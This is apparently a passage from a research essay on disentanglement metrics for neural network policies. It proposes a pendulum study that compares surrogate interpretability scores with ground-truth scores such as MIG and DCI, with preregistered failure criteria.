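The penalty clearly concentrated the information in the designated units, although the network as a whole lost some of it. Whether this counts as disentanglement is less clear. The block contained all six joints, so no other joint's information could leak in. Without the penalty, nothing encourages the network to use those six units instead of the others, so a low score is expected. A network with only six units and no penalty would be a better comparison. The experiment also has no learned policy, since a fixed controller moved the arm.

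It is fairer to score many robot variables as blocks. The pendulum's cosine and sine describe one angle, so treating them as a block avoids the misleading MIG of zero. Joshi and colleagues found a similar problem with MCC, which was only about 0.85 for a perfect sine-and-cosine code. Blocks can also group joints that always move together, or all the paths from one tree.

The evaluator has to fix the blocks before computing any scores, because a single block containing every variable and every unit would look perfect. A block score also needs two numbers, one for how well the chosen units predict the block's variables and one for how much information those units add about the remaining variables once the block's variables are known.

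### The missing comparison

Wang and colleagues compared their scores with rule size, neuron removals and people's predictions, but not with ground-truth scores for the same policies. That comparison would show whether a high score on decision paths predicts a high score on known factors. The pendulum is a cheap place to start:

1. **Task.** At the start of each episode, draw a target angle, the rod's mass and the strength of a steady wind independently, and give all three to the policy. These are the known task factors, along with the angle and velocity.
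2. **Policies.** Train six architectures with 20 seeds each, and replace any policy that fails a performance threshold set in advance. Include some training settings that encourage separate units and some that encourage mixing, so that the ground-truth scores cover a wide range.
3. **Ground-truth scores.** For networks without memory, feed in every combination of factor values on a grid. For recurrent networks, use rollouts and correct for the dependence that remains. Compute modularity, MIG and DCI, with the angle's cosine and sine treated as a block.
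4. **Surrogate measures.** Fit trees to separate rollouts and compute the calibrated scores, using both each policy's own paths and a shared pool. Calculate the conditional information exactly as well as with the lower bound. Add Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking as a label-free score.
5. **Analysis.** Calculate the rank correlation between each surrogate and its ground-truth counterpart within each architecture, then average the six results. This prevents one unusual architecture from producing the whole correlation. Resample policies within architectures to get a 95% interval.

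Before training begins, the evaluator should also write down which results count as failure. A reasonable rule is that a surrogate fails if the upper end of the interval for its correlation with the ground truth is below 0.5. A surrogate with a correlation of 0.5 would rank about two-thirds of pairs of policies in the same order as the ground truth. With 120 policies and a true correlation of 0.5, the interval would run from roughly 0.34 to 0.63, so a borderline surrogate would get an inconclusive result. If the true correlation were 0.2, the surrogate would fail about nine times in ten. The surrogate should also fail if a trivial measure, such as the number of paths per neuron, predicts the ground truth equally well.

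Rotated copies of a policy would add a stricter test of surrogate measures. If the policy's last hidden layer feeds a linear output, one can rotate the layer's responses and adjust the output weights to cancel the rotation. The policy behaves exactly as before, but its units are mixed differently. Across these copies, a useful surrogate should usually fall when the ground-truth score falls.

The evaluator still chooses which known factors to list, as the energy example showed. The evaluator should choose a second list in advance, with quantities such as the distance to the target and the rod's energy, and report both sets of correlations. If a surrogate agrees with only one list, it measures something narrower than disentanglement in general. A surrogate that passes on the pendulum would then need the same test in CausalWorld, with factors such as a block's mass and its goal position.

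| Type of score | What it needs | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth | Factor values for every sample, and enough variation to separate the factors | Which units carry which known factors, and known factors that no unit carries, if the score checks for them | Quantities outside the list, such as energy; correlated factors can distort the result |
| Pseudo-factor | Rollouts with neuron responses, and state variables or another source of factors | How neurons relate to readable rules or measured behaviour | Factors that the trees or logs leave out; scores on a network's own paths are partly circular |
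| Label-free | Usually several networks trained from different seeds, with shared inputs | Units or patterns of training that recur across seeds, or separation between observed features | What the units mean, mixtures that every seed learns, and often missing factors |
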